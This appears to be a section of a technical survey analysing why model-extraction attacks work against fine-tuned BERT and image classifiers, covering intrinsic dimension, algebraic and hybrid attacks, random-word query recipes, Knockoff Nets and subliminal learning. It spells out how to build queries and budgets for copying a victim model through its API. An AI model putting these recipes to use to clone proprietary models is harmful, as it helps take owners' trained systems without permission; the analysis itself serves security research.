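There is a way to count effective degrees of freedom that doesn't assume linearity. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a list of d numbers and P is a fixed random map that spreads them over all the weights. Only z changes during training. The researchers tried values of d from 10 to 10,000 and looked for the smallest one that gave 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They call this the *intrinsic dimension* of the task for that model. Two of their tasks were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP, which asks the same about two questions.

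| Pretrained model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

The figures are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of weights in these models. They come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer, which helped in most cases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and difficult tasks needed more than easy ones. As a RoBERTa-base was pretrained from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of later tasks kept falling, although the model had never seen those tasks. Pretraining therefore provides much of what a model would otherwise have to learn from a company's own data, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it for free.

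The 90% target is easier than it sounds, because if full fine-tuning gets 85%, the target is 76.5%. For MRPC, Radiya-Dixit and Wang report a score for calling every pair a paraphrase, which implies an accuracy of about 68%. So 207 numbers were enough to get RoBERTa-large most of the way from a constant answer to a good classifier, but they don't reproduce the fine-tuned model or specify the victim's Δ. The company trained its weights in the ordinary way, and Aghajanyan and colleagues say nobody has shown that ordinary training stays in such a small space.

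Their experiment does suggest that good solutions are common near θ₀, since even a random choice of P usually contains one. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that good solutions are also common among copies of BERT-base with some pretrained weights set to zero. They trained only the choice of which weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Zeroing 12.9% of the weights gave 81.5% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84.3% for normal fine-tuning. On SST-2, zeroing 7.4% gave 91.3%, compared with 92.7%. When they shuffled the pretrained weights first, the method failed on MRPC, so it depended on the pretrained weights.

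An attacker who wants only accuracy can therefore accept any of many solutions, but getting a copy to agree closely with the victim is harder. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an extraction attack on an image classifier with access to the victim's architecture, starting weights, training data and optimiser settings. The copy still agreed with the victim on only 94.25% of test images.

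A company that fine-tunes with LoRA limits the number of unknowns by design. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and a width of 768. Suppose the company applies LoRA of rank 4 to the query and value matrices, two of the matrices in each attention layer. At this rank and width, LoRA trains 6,144 weights for each matrix. There are 24 such matrices, so the company trains

24 × 6,144 = 147,456

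weights in the backbone, or about 0.17% of the model's 86 million. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged if fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour, which helps to explain why so few weights are enough.

The number of unknown parameters doesn't directly give the number of queries needed. A soft label from a ten-class model supplies nine equations, so solving for 147,456 unknowns would take about 16,000 queries even if the equations were linear. They aren't, because LoRA multiplies its two thin matrices together. But a copy that only has to match the victim's outputs on ordinary inputs may need far fewer queries.

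Intrinsic dimension is similarly linked to the number of training examples, N. For models trained through P, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive an upper bound of order √(d/N) on the gap between training error and test error, so a smaller d suggests that fewer examples may be enough. But this is only an upper limit, its constant is unspecified, and it assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the test inputs, when attackers often lack such examples.

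### What happens to the algebraic attack

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured how fine-tuning the backbone affects the equation-solving attack. They trained a series of victim models, keeping the head's learning rate at 0.00002 and raising the backbone's from zero to the same value. The attacker always used features from the public BERT. Changing the backbone's learning rate in effect varies the size of Δ. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the distance between pretrained and fine-tuned weights is roughly proportional to the learning rate, at least for a language model with 30 million parameters.

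Agreement started at 100% with the frozen backbone and fell as the learning rate rose. The table gives the results at the highest rate.

| Task | Backbone | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-base | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| SST-2 | BERT-small | 87% | 1,821 | 79% |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |
| MNLI | BERT-small | 77% | 3,584 | 44% |

When the victim has fine-tuned its backbone, usually no linear head on the public features can give the same scores as the victim's model. More queries only bring the attacker closer to the best linear head those features allow. In the experiments, agreement with the victim rose quickly at first but improved little beyond about 1,536 queries.

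On SST-2 the compromise is quite good, because the public features already largely separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) helps explain this with its finding that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of the clusters of examples with different labels. On MNLI, a linear head on the public features could barely do the task, and 44% agreement is only about ten points above guessing.

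The choice of queries also mattered. For the fine-tuned SST-2 victim, 1,536 real sentences gave 81% agreement on other real sentences and 89% on random strings of words. The same number of random strings gave 90% agreement on random strings but only 63% on real sentences. With a frozen backbone, the same linear head is correct for every input, so almost any varied queries work. Once fine-tuning has changed the backbone, the best linear head depends on the kind of input.

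### The hybrid attack

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the algebra with the ordinary extraction loop to get better features. The attacker first fine-tunes the public backbone on the victim's soft labels, which gives a copy with its own backbone ĝ and head. The attacker then keeps ĝ but replaces the head, running the same queries through ĝ and solving the linear equations for a new one. This second step needs no further queries to the victim and very little computation.

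It can help because the two heads come from different objectives. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, whereas the algebra directly minimises the squared error in the log-probabilities. But the improvement can't be large, because both versions share the backbone, which largely determines their predictions.

The researchers tried the attack on six pretrained models and three tasks. The third task was AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. They used sentences from Wikipedia as queries, and for MNLI they made the second sentence of each pair by replacing three words of the first at random. The smaller query budget was twice the number of features, or 1,536 queries for BERT-base, and the larger was 10% of the size of the victim's training set. These are the results for BERT-base.

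| Task | Victim's accuracy | Queries | Agreement, trained copy | Agreement, hybrid copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 1,536 | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 6,734 | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| AG News | 95.5% | 1,536 | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| AG News | 95.5% | 12,000 | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 1,536 | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 39,270 | 75.2% | 74.7% |

With the larger budgets, the hybrid attack improved accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and agreement in 14. The biggest gain was three points of accuracy and four of agreement, for DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on MNLI. BERT-base benefited only on AG News.

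The second step more often made the result worse with the smaller budgets. For RoBERTa-base on AG News, it cut agreement from 91.7% to 81.9%. The researchers think the learned features were still too far from the victim's. With only about twice as many answers as unknowns per class, a least-squares fit can't average out those errors well.

### Why a task can be expensive despite the shared backbone

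The table also lets us check whether having few unknowns means needing few queries. The attacker and all three victims started from the same BERT-base, yet 1,536 queries were nearly enough to copy the victim on SST-2 and almost useless on MNLI, where random guessing would agree with the victim about a third of the time. On SST-2, the trained copy was right on 87.3% of the sentences and agreed with the victim on 91.6%, so it must have repeated more than half of the victim's mistakes. Quadrupling the number of queries added less than two percentage points of agreement on SST-2, while using 25 times as many added 37 points on MNLI.

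The number of classes doesn't explain the difference, since AG News has four and MNLI three. BERT doesn't explain it either, since all six pretrained models stayed between 33% and 38% agreement on MNLI with the smaller budget. Even with 39,270 queries, one of them, ALBERT, reached only 41%.

A better explanation is how much of the skill the company had to add. Fine-tuning the BERT-base victim's backbone instead of freezing it raised accuracy by 16 points on SST-2 and by 40 on MNLI. The frozen heads were probably undertrained, so these figures overstate what Δ contributed, but the difference between the tasks is large. Judging a film review, as in SST-2, often depends on words like "dull" or "moving", which a pretrained backbone already represents well. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as in MNLI, requires comparing the two. Most of that ability came from fine-tuning, so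 the attacker has to learn it from the victim's answers.

Those answers help only if the queries make the victim use the ability. A Wikipedia sentence paired with a copy that has three words changed at random is unlike most pairs in MNLI, where people wrote the second sentence for the task. The victim will label such a pair, but the label may reveal little about how it handles real ones. In the linear picture, the Jacobians of these queries would cover only a small part of what is needed to match the victim on the test sentences.

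The few-shot experiments support this explanation. Malladi and colleagues got 59.2% accuracy on MNLI from RoBERTa-base with 48 labelled pairs and 68.7% with 192. In the extraction experiments, the same RoBERTa-base got 35.5% after 1,536 queries. The few-shot model had real MNLI pairs, correct labels, a prompt instead of a random head, and a learning rate chosen by search, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Wrong labels from the victim can't account for much of the gap, because the victim was right 88% of the time. The attacker's sentences and training method therefore contributed to the failure, as did the task, and an attacker with a few hundred realistic pairs might do much better.

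## Why random words can copy a BERT classifier

Krishna and colleagues copied BERT classifiers by querying them with strings of random words, and the copies kept most of the victim's accuracy. Random words ought to make worse queries than Wikipedia sentences, which worked poorly for MNLI when the attacker could send only 1,536 of them, but these attacks used larger query budgets. The attacker had no examples from the victim's task. The victim and the copy both started from the public BERT-large, and both used full fine-tuning.

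Random words may work because the copy and the victim start from the same pretrained weights, so every answer reveals something about how the victim's weights changed during fine-tuning, even if the query is nonsense. Another possible explanation is that good pretrained features pick up enough from a jumble of words for the victim's answers to reflect its task. In that case, an attacker with a different good backbone should do about as well.

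### Building the queries

For SST-2, the film-review task, the attacker took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each random query, it sampled a length from those of real sentences and drew that many words from the list, all equally likely. One query was "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the victim scored as 76.5% negative. For the "Wikipedia" queries, the attacker used real sentences but replaced every word outside the list with a random word from it.

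Tasks with two inputs needed extra rules. For MNLI, the attacker made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three words at random. SQuAD pairs a passage with a question whose answer is a stretch of words from the passage. For the passage, the attacker used either a real Wikipedia paragraph or random words drawn according to their frequency. To make the question, the attacker took 5 to 15 words from the passage, put a word such as "what" or "where" in front, and added a question mark at the end. BoolQ also pairs a passage with a question, but the answer is yes or no, so the attacker began those questions with words like "is" or "can".

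These rules mattered more than grammar. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences for MNLI, the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy, while random words with three replacements gave 76.3%. The victim almost always labeled unrelated sentences "neutral" or "contradiction", and it mostly labeled pairs "entailment" when the second sentence was a shuffled version of the first. Replacing a few words produced a balanced mix of labels. On SQuAD, dropping the question word and the question mark lowered the random-word copy's score from 79.1 to 71.0. The attacker therefore needs to know what the task's inputs look like, though no real examples are required.

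### Results and query budgets

The table shows the copies made with as many queries as the victim had training examples. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Random words: accuracy | Random words: agreement | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
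| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 78.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |

On SST-2, the copy trained on random words was only three points less accurate than the victim. The accuracy and agreement figures together imply that it repeated about 70% of the victim's mistakes, though many of those were probably on reviews that are hard for any classifier.

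Krishna and colleagues also varied the query budget from a tenth of the victim's training set to ten times its size.

| Task | Queries made from | 0.1× | 0.2× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | random words | 75.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| SST-2 | Wikipedia | 89.6% | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | random words | 59.1% | 70.6% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| MNLI | Wikipedia | 68.0% | 71.6% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
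| SQuAD | random words | 60.6 F1 | 68.5 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 85.8 F1 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 72.4 F1 | 79.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 89.4 F1 |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia | 62.1% | 63.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

Random words are less efficient queries than Wikipedia text. On SQuAD, the attacker needed about ten times as many of them to match the results from Wikipedia queries. On MNLI, both kinds levelled off below 80% accuracy, even with 3.9 million made-up pairs, whereas BERT-large reached 81.9% when Krishna and colleagues trained it on 39,270 real labelled pairs, a tenth of the original data.

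On BoolQ, training a copy on random words did not converge. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer may carry too little information for such a difficult task, or that the victim may have been too inaccurate to learn from. The victim scored 76.1% on a test where always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. Even a copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored no higher than 62.1% with the smallest budget, though 471,350 queries brought it to 72.7% accuracy and 84.7% agreement with the victim.

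The kind of task is a more likely reason than the small amount of information per answer. A random string can contain "dull" or "moving", which will affect the SST-2 victim's score, but a random passage doesn't state any fact that a yes-or-no question could be about. The small amount of information per answer can't be the whole reason, because the SST-2 victim also chose between two answers and about 13,500 random queries were enough to copy it fairly well.

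### How victims answer nonsense

A victim's answer to a random query depends heavily on the random seed used in its training. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned five SQuAD victims on the same data, changing only the seed. Pairs of victims agreed at an average of 90.4 F1 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. If random queries had something like a right answer, the victims should have agreed on it more closely.

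Krishna and colleagues sorted a large pool of queries by how much the five victims agreed on them, then trained copies on subsets of equal size. The high-agreement subsets consistently gave better copies than random subsets, and far better ones than the low-agreement subsets, especially when the subsets were small. An attacker with access to only one victim can't sort queries this way, but could perhaps train several copies and look for queries on which those agree.

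When three annotators answered twenty random-word questions on which all five victims agreed, they matched the victims' answer exactly only 22% of the time. The figure was 23% for Wikipedia queries and 77% for real SQuAD questions. The annotators said they had looked for words that the question and passage shared and picked an entity on that basis. The victims may partly do the same, but most of their shared answers remain unexplained.

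These findings fit the idea that random queries work because they exercise skills that any model trained for the task would have. They don't rule out the shared-weights explanation, in which answers peculiar to one victim also carry information about its weights, because Krishna and colleagues scored the subsets by accuracy on real questions, and copying those answers would not raise accuracy.

### Why an answer to nonsense still constrains the weights

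In the linear approximation, fine-tuning changes the scores for an input x by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian and Δ is the weight change. Each answer therefore gives the attacker an equation for Δ. This is as true for random words as for a film review, because the attacker can compute J(x) for either.

Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a theorem about training on such answers in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the theorem, a "teacher" and a "student" start from identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To first order, the student's step can't move it away from the teacher or increase the loss that the teacher was reducing. Zhang and Chen restate the core of the argument in a few lines in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

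Suppose the copy starts at the public weights θ₀, the victim has weights θ₀ + Δ, and the copy trains on half the squared difference between their scores for a query x. At the start that difference is about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the copy's weights by

δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the copy has moved in the victim's direction:

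Δ·δ = η Δᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, and this one is zero only if, to first order, the victim and the public model give the same scores for x. The argument also works for training on probabilities with cross-entropy, because softmax only inserts a matrix without negative eigenvalues between J(x)ᵀ and J(x). If Δ was a small gradient step on the company's loss, it points in the direction in which that loss falls fastest, so a copy that moves partly along Δ also reduces the loss.

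An example with two weights shows how much this guarantees. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the public weights are (0, 0), and the victim's weights are (1, 0.5). The attacker sends the meaningless query (3, −1) and gets the score 2.5. With η = 0.1, one step moves the copy's weights to (0.75, −0.25). The step's inner product with Δ is 0.625, which equals 0.1 × 2.5², and the distance to the victim's weights falls from 1.12 to 0.79. But the second weight has moved in the wrong direction, so for the input (0, 1), where the victim's score is 0.5, the copy's score has gone from 0 to −0.25.

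So a single query can make the copy closer to the victim overall but worse on a particular input. More queries fix this if they differ enough. In the example, a second query such as (1, 2) gives a second equation, and the two equations determine both weights. For cases with too few queries to determine all the weights, Phuong and Lampert prove a bound on how often a linear copy disagrees with the original, but they assume that the queries and test inputs come from the same distribution, which an attacker who sends random words can't count on.

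### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes a version in which the network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It trains on images of pure noise to match the teacher's three extra outputs, without any digit images, labels or digit scores.

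Across 100 random seeds, Kitkana and Arora's student models recognised 55.3% of test digits on average, with results from 26.3% to 76.0%. Guessing gives about 10%. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). Their student reached 75.2% when it started from the teacher's initial weights, but a control that started from different random weights reached only 9.5%. With the teacher's initial weights, the student still reached 73.1% when only the hidden layer could change, so the skill passes through the backbone.

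The control shows that shared initialisation is essential in this experiment, but it is a poor guide to extraction. The student never trains its digit outputs, which work only because the teacher's digit outputs started from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, its digit outputs would be a random layer unrelated to digits, and it would score near 10% even if training on noise had given it excellent features. An extraction attacker avoids this problem by training the head on the victim's answers.

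The experiment also tests what happens after the first step, where the theorem no longer applies. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each training step with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps. When they removed this overlap from every step, final accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. A small bias that persists for many steps is therefore enough to transfer a skill, but a model can reproduce the teacher's answers to noise almost perfectly without learning the skill.

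### From the theorem to a real victim

The theorem covers a teacher trained for one small step, but a BERT classifier behind an API has been trained for thousands. In similar digit experiments, Zhang and Chen varied how far the teacher moved from the shared start. The student's accuracy first rose with distance, because a better teacher gives a stronger signal, then fell once the linear approximation no longer held. Fine-tuning moves BERT's weights only slightly, but earlier measurements on other models suggest that it often still takes a model outside the range where the approximation holds.

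The head is a more serious difference. The theorem requires every weight to start out the same, but the company and the attacker each start the head from their own random numbers. Let A be the victim's trained head, A′ the attacker's random head, v₀ the public features of a query and u the change that fine-tuning made to them. The victim's scores are A(v₀ + u) and the copy's first scores are A′v₀. The inner product of the copy's first backbone step with the victim's backbone change is then

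η (A′u)·(A(v₀ + u) − A′v₀).

This reduces to η‖Au‖² when A′ = A, as in the theorem, but it can be positive or negative when A′ is unrelated to A, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Some of the alignment may return as the attacker's head learns. But heads change slowly at BERT's usual learning rates, so the victim and the copy probably each adjust their features to suit their own random head. If so, the copy can learn the same task through different changes to its backbone. The theorem applies better to prompted language models, whose output layer is public, than to the classifiers that Krishna and colleagues copied.

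A classifier also returns very little information per query. Each SST-2 answer contains one independent number, so the attack collected 67,349 numbers about a network with 340 million weights, or one for every 5,000 weights. In one of Zhang and Chen's digit experiments, the student received 614,400 numbers about a network with roughly 100,000 weights. Li and colleagues found that the student's accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of extra outputs from one to ten, then levelled off at about 83%.

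Zhang and Chen also tested whether ordinary task outputs reveal other things that a network has learned. They trained each network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught one copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. A second copy of the original network, the student, was trained only to match the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. With a narrow network with one hidden layer, the student picked up about 41% of the confusion. It picked up less with wider networks and practically none with convolutional ones. (With the quantum networks that are the paper's main subject, it picked up 95%.) An extraction attacker has an easier job because the API's outputs are about the task the attacker wants to copy. But the result suggests that answers to one kind of input can leave much of Δ hidden.

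Finally, the guarantee requires soft labels. Suppose the public model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and the victim gives it 0.6. Training on the soft label moves the copy down towards 0.6, but training on the hard label "positive" moves it up, away from the victim. If the attack depended on this guarantee, hard labels should have made the copies much less accurate. But the Wikipedia copies were almost as accurate with hard labels as with soft ones. Krishna and colleagues did not report the same comparison for random words, but the result suggests that the attack works mostly for some reason other than the guarantee.

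### Rival accounts of subliminal learning

The best-known examples of subliminal learning come from language models. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student, based on the same public model, on the rest. In Li and colleagues' version with Qwen2.5-7B, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% before training. These experiments resemble extraction with meaningless queries, but the prompted teacher still has the public weights, so there is no Δ to recover and the theorem applies only by analogy. Papers from 2026 offer several explanations for the effect, with different implications for copying a classifier.

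Li and colleagues extend the theorem's algebra. After a step on query x, the scores for another input x′ change by

η J(x′)J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The product J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is a kernel that measures how strongly training on x affects the model's output on x′. Li and colleagues argue that random inputs overlap a little with almost all other inputs, while realistic inputs overlap with only a narrow range. Consistent with this, the student learned digits better from noise than from real pictures of digits. With Qwen, the student named the cat in 90.8% of its answers when the teacher had continued random numbers, 63.1% when it had responded to gibberish and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions.

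Krishna and colleagues found the opposite, with Wikipedia text beating random words on every task and at every budget. This is probably because the student sees different kinds of outputs in the two settings. In the digit experiment, the teacher's extra outputs don't directly represent digits, so real pictures have no special value. An extraction attacker receives the outputs for the task itself, so realistic inputs directly show the behaviour the copy should learn.

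Another explanation is that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations in one direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the cat prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average and found that training shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. When they undid the student's shift, more than half of its new preference disappeared. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing. The vector makes a model favour cats and, as a side effect, changes the numbers it writes. This side effect differs between models, which would explain why the preference usually fails to transfer when teacher and student have different bases.

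Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also attribute the effect to accidental connections inside a particular network. They treat the teacher as a nearly random network that turns "loves cats" into a slight, meaningless change in its numbers. A student with the same accidental connections can recover the preference for cats from that change. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. If the link between cats and numbers came from meaning, the noise should have weakened it.

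Hadley and Gultepe, however, disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. They found that a student imitates a steering vector if the teacher's preference came from one, but not if it came from a prompt. The two groups mostly used different models. Blank and colleagues also derived their vectors from the cat prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests to describe various animals. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, though Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers.

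In all three accounts, the student in the language-model experiments picks up something simple from the teacher. Li and colleagues had a student match only a few randomly chosen entries of the teacher's 3,584-number internal state, and two to five entries were enough for it to name the cat in 50% to 63% of answers. Learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another requires a much more complicated change to a model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire abilities in this way, including better letter counting and predicting the outputs of a randomly initialised network, but the effect depended on the exact setup.

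### Full fine-tuning

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, the setting in which subliminal learning has been hardest to reproduce in language models. Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. It appeared only when they trained with LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reached the same result and concluded that the phenomenon was a by-product of LoRA. They also found it fragile. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

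Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed in November that full fine-tuning can transfer a preference if the student sees enough different data. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat in 3% of answers, while a student with a LoRA of rank 1 did so in 87%. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Their explanation is that a flexible model can memorise a small set, but with many different examples it is easier to learn what produced them. They also corrected Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer peaks at a middle LoRA rank. The peak came from using one learning rate for every rank, and it vanished when they tuned the rate for each rank.

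So subliminal learning can still happen with full fine-tuning, but it needs far more data. Krishna and colleagues used 67,349 queries for SST-2 and 87,599 for SQuAD, which is between the amount that failed and the amount that worked. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks are so different. A list of numbers also gives the student many tokens to learn from, whereas an SST-2 answer contains a single probability. Their copies seem unlikely to have learned much through subliminal learning.

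### What pretrained features can explain

The pretrained-features explanation is that BERT's features for a random string still reflect the words in it, and an SST-2 victim's score depends partly on which words are favourable or unfavourable. If the random queries averaged 20 words, each of the 10,000 words on the attacker's list appeared about 135 times in the SST-2 attack. The attacker was in effect measuring the sentiment of every common word repeatedly in different contexts. Pretraining also helps the copy generalise, because it gives words with similar meanings similar features. A copy that learns about "dull" therefore also learns something about "tedious".

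This explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures. Random words worked best on SST-2, where single words reveal much about the answer. They worked less well on MNLI and SQuAD, where the attacker's rules created some word overlap that could affect the victim's output, and failed on BoolQ, where words alone reveal very little about the answer. The theorem does not obviously explain this order.

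It also explains why the copy didn't have to be built on BERT. On SQuAD with random queries, a copy built on XLNet, a different public language model, scored 80.9 F1, compared with 79.1 for the copy built on BERT and 55.9 for a network without a pretrained language model. The argument about Δ doesn't apply to the XLNet copy, because it shared no starting weights with its victim.

Those scores measure only accuracy, so sharing the victim's pretrained weights might still help a copy imitate the victim's peculiarities. Krishna and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. If the shared start had let the copy recover much of the victim's Δ, the two should have answered new random-word questions similarly. The SQuAD copy trained on random words matched its victim on such questions at only 50.5 F1, compared with 41.2 for two victims trained separately. For Wikipedia queries, the figures were 59.2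 and 53.0. The copies were weaker models than the victims, which may have lowered their agreement somewhat. Even so, training on 87,599 of the victim's answers brought the copy only six to nine points closer to the victim than a separately trained model was.

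## Does the attacker need the same backbone or only a good one?

An attacker using XLNet successfully copied a BERT victim, which suggests that any good backbone is enough. But in an attack on a bird classifier, switching to a different public backbone cut the copy's accuracy from 71% to 7%. These results can both be right because the experiments varied more than which backbone the attacker used. Some also varied the backbone's quality, its pretraining data, or how well the queries suited the task.

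A good backbone seems to be enough for an accurate copy if the queries resemble the victim's task. Using the same backbone as the victim matters more when the queries have little to do with the task, or when the copy has to repeat the victim's mistakes.

### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers by sending them large numbers of unrelated photographs and training a copy on the answers. Researchers still use this as a standard attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026). The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data, architecture or what its classes mean, but receives a probability for every class. The photographs come from ImageNet or another public collection, and the copy starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In a more elaborate version, the attacker learns which kinds of photograph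 to send, favouring those for which the victim's answers are confident and varied and the copy's predictions are still poor.

The victims were ResNet-34 networks, which also started from ImageNet weights. Their tasks were Caltech-256, Indoor-67, CUBS200 (200 species of bird) and Diabetic5 (five grades of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina). ImageNet contains 42% of the Caltech classes, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the disease grades.

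*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and added two tasks, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. The victim and the copy were both pretrained ResNet-34s. The table gives accuracy.

| Task | Victim, Orekondy and colleagues | Copy | Victim, Atli and colleagues | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 78.8% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
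| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 47.7% | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | | | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | | | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The copies of the bird classifiers did well even though the attacker sent hardly any pictures of the species those classifiers were trained to recognise. Copies did worse on classes that the victim rarely predicted. For instance, the CIFAR-10 victim rarely labelled an ImageNet photograph "horse" or "deer", and its copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%.

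The query photographs have little to do with the victim's task, but they are related to its backbone, which was pretrained on ImageNet, as was the copy's. Knockoff Nets therefore demonstrates extraction with an attacker's backbone that is good, matches the victim's and suits the queries. To find out which of these properties matters, researchers have to remove each one separately.

### Attackers without a pretrained backbone

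Without pretrained weights, an attacker's copy is much less accurate. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) copied a ResNet-34 trained on Caltech-256 by querying it with 10,000 images from the same dataset, which are about the most helpful queries an attacker could have. A ResNet-34 copy reached 78.1% accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights, almost equal to the victim's 78.4%, but only 20.1% when it started from random weights. Changing the size of the untrained network made little difference, with 21.8% for a ResNet-18 and 21.1% for a ResNet-50.

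Zhang and colleagues conclude that shared pretraining gives the attacker knowledge of the victim as well as good features. Their experiment can't separate the two, because it didn't include a copy with a different pretrained backbone. Ten thousand pictures is also only 39 per class, which is probably too few to train a ResNet well from random weights, even with correct labels. With enough queries, an attacker can do without pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to copy a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached 18.1% after 100,000 queries and 77.8% after a million, compared with 84.5% for the victim.

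In the SQuAD experiments, Krishna and colleagues replaced the attacker's BERT with QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million parameters and no pretrained language model. They also checked whether QANet could learn the task from real questions.

| Questions used for training | Answers used for training | QANet | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | correct answers | 79.6 F1 | 90.6 F1 |
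| Real SQuAD questions | victim's answers | 79.5 F1 | |
| Wikipedia queries | victim's answers | 58.9 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| Random words | victim's answers | 55.9 F1 | 79.1 F1 |

When the questions were real, QANet scored almost as well after learning from the victim's answers as from the correct ones. Artificial queries lowered its score by 20.7 points with Wikipedia text and 23.7 with random words, while BERT-large lost 4.5 and 11.5 points. Pretraining therefore helps a copy learn from unrealistic queries, in addition to raising its quality across the board.

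QANet did have one pretrained component, a table of word vectors called GloVe that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways. Without it, the score with random-word queries fell from 55.9 to 43.2. GloVe doesn't use BERT's weights, so the 12.7 points it added must come from general knowledge of words.

### Victims without a pretrained backbone

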